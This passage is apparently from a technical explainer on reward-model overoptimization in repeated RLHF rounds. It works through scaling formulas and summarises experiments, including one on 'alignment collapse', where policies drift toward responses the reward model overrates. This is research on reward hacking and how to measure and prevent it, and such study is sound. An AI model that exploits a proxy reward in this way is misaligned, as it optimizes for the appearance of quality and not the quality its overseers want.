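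Real reward models have no such guarantee. For a response unlike anything in the training data, the best estimate in Aouad and colleagues' model is the overall mean, but a neural network extends the patterns it has learned and can give the response an extreme score. The equality is also an average over possible datasets, so one unlucky dataset can produce a proxy that lowers gold reward. Still, the equality provides a useful check when proxy and gold scores are on the same scale, because the gap between the two curves then shows how far the proxy is from a best estimate. This gap usually opens well before gold reward peaks.

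### Repeated training with fresh reward models

Developers often train in rounds. They collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, train a new reward model on them, and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used the RL form to estimate what this gains. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, each gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

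d(α − β log d + β log k).

Over the same total distance d, k rounds give βd log k more gold reward than a single round. In the example with α = 0.783 and β = 0.3, four rounds raise gold reward at d = 5 from 1.5 to 3.6.

Part of this result has nothing to do with the RL form. For any curve R(d), k equal rounds that simply add up give

k·R(d/k),

which is the original curve stretched by k in both directions. The peak is therefore k times as far out and k times as high, whatever the formula. In nats it is k² times as far. With four rounds, the example's peak moves from 25 to 400 nats and from a height of 1.5 to 6. All of this comes from assuming that rounds add up.

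The log k term comes from the RL form. In the best-of-n form, the gain at fixed d is βd²(1 − 1/k), which never exceeds βd². When a fixed distance d is split into many short rounds, each round uses only the start of the curve, so the total gold reward approaches the initial slope times d. The RL form has an infinite initial slope, so its total grows without limit as k increases. At d = 5 in the example, more than 41 rounds would take gold reward above the limit of √2·σ·d for normal scores with σ = 1. Gao and colleagues expected this kind of breakdown and say the result can hold only up to some maximum k.

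The assumption that distances add is also doubtful. It holds when every round pushes the policy in the same direction, as successive steps against a single proxy seem to do. But a fresh proxy is supposed to correct the errors of the last one, so it should push in a different direction. If the rounds' directions are unrelated and the changes are small, K adds instead of d, and four rounds of 25 nats each would end at about 100 nats instead of 400.

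### What happened in four rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters, proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model of 7 billion. In each round they added comparisons for 1,000 instructions and ran 6,000 steps of PPO, with eight random seeds in most settings. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, though some remained after the fourth. For most methods, the improvements became small after the third round.

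The best method was to pool the comparisons from all rounds and restart from the initial policy each time. Every round then begins at d = 0, so the distances don't add. The improvement comes from a better proxy, which means the coefficients changed. The proxy is better partly because its training set is larger. But when Wolf and colleagues trained the proxy only on the newest 1,000 comparisons, the fourth round was still much better than the first, especially at high KL, with no more data. Comparisons of an optimized policy's responses evidently make the proxy more accurate in the region where it used to fail.

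In the first round, gold scores fell below zero at KL divergences beyond about 200 nats. If a score of zero is the initial policy's level, this is a measured zero crossing. In the fourth round, gold scores stayed positive at high KL for every way of combining the data when the policy restarted from its initial state.

The k-round formula describes a different procedure, in which each round continues from the previous round's policy, and this procedure did worst. The policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, with its mean gold score staying at or below zero in the third and fourth. Results improved steadily when each round started from a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights, but they didn't catch up with those from restarting at the initial policy.

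This is weaker evidence against the formula than it looks. The gain of βd log k comes from short rounds that stop before they do much harm, but these rounds ran well past their peaks. Under the formula, k rounds that each end below zero lose k times as much as one. A fair test would stop each round near its peak. It would also show whether a policy that has narrowed its range of responses can still gain as much in the next round.

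The coefficients could also get worse over repeated rounds of training. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse rounds in which each new reward model learns from the current policy's responses. Ordinary training ignores the policy's influence on the next reward model. The policy then drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on them can reinforce the error. In small-scale tests, Gauthier and colleagues found this collapse particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. Penalising the policy's influence on the next reward model prevented the collapse in these tests and in an experiment with a 1B language model.

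Even over two rounds, the total gain depends a good deal on whether the coefficients improve or worsen. In the RL example, if the gains add, two rounds of d = 5 with β = 0.3 gain 3.0 in total. The total is 3.8 if β falls to 0.2 in the second round and 2.2 if it rises to 0.4.
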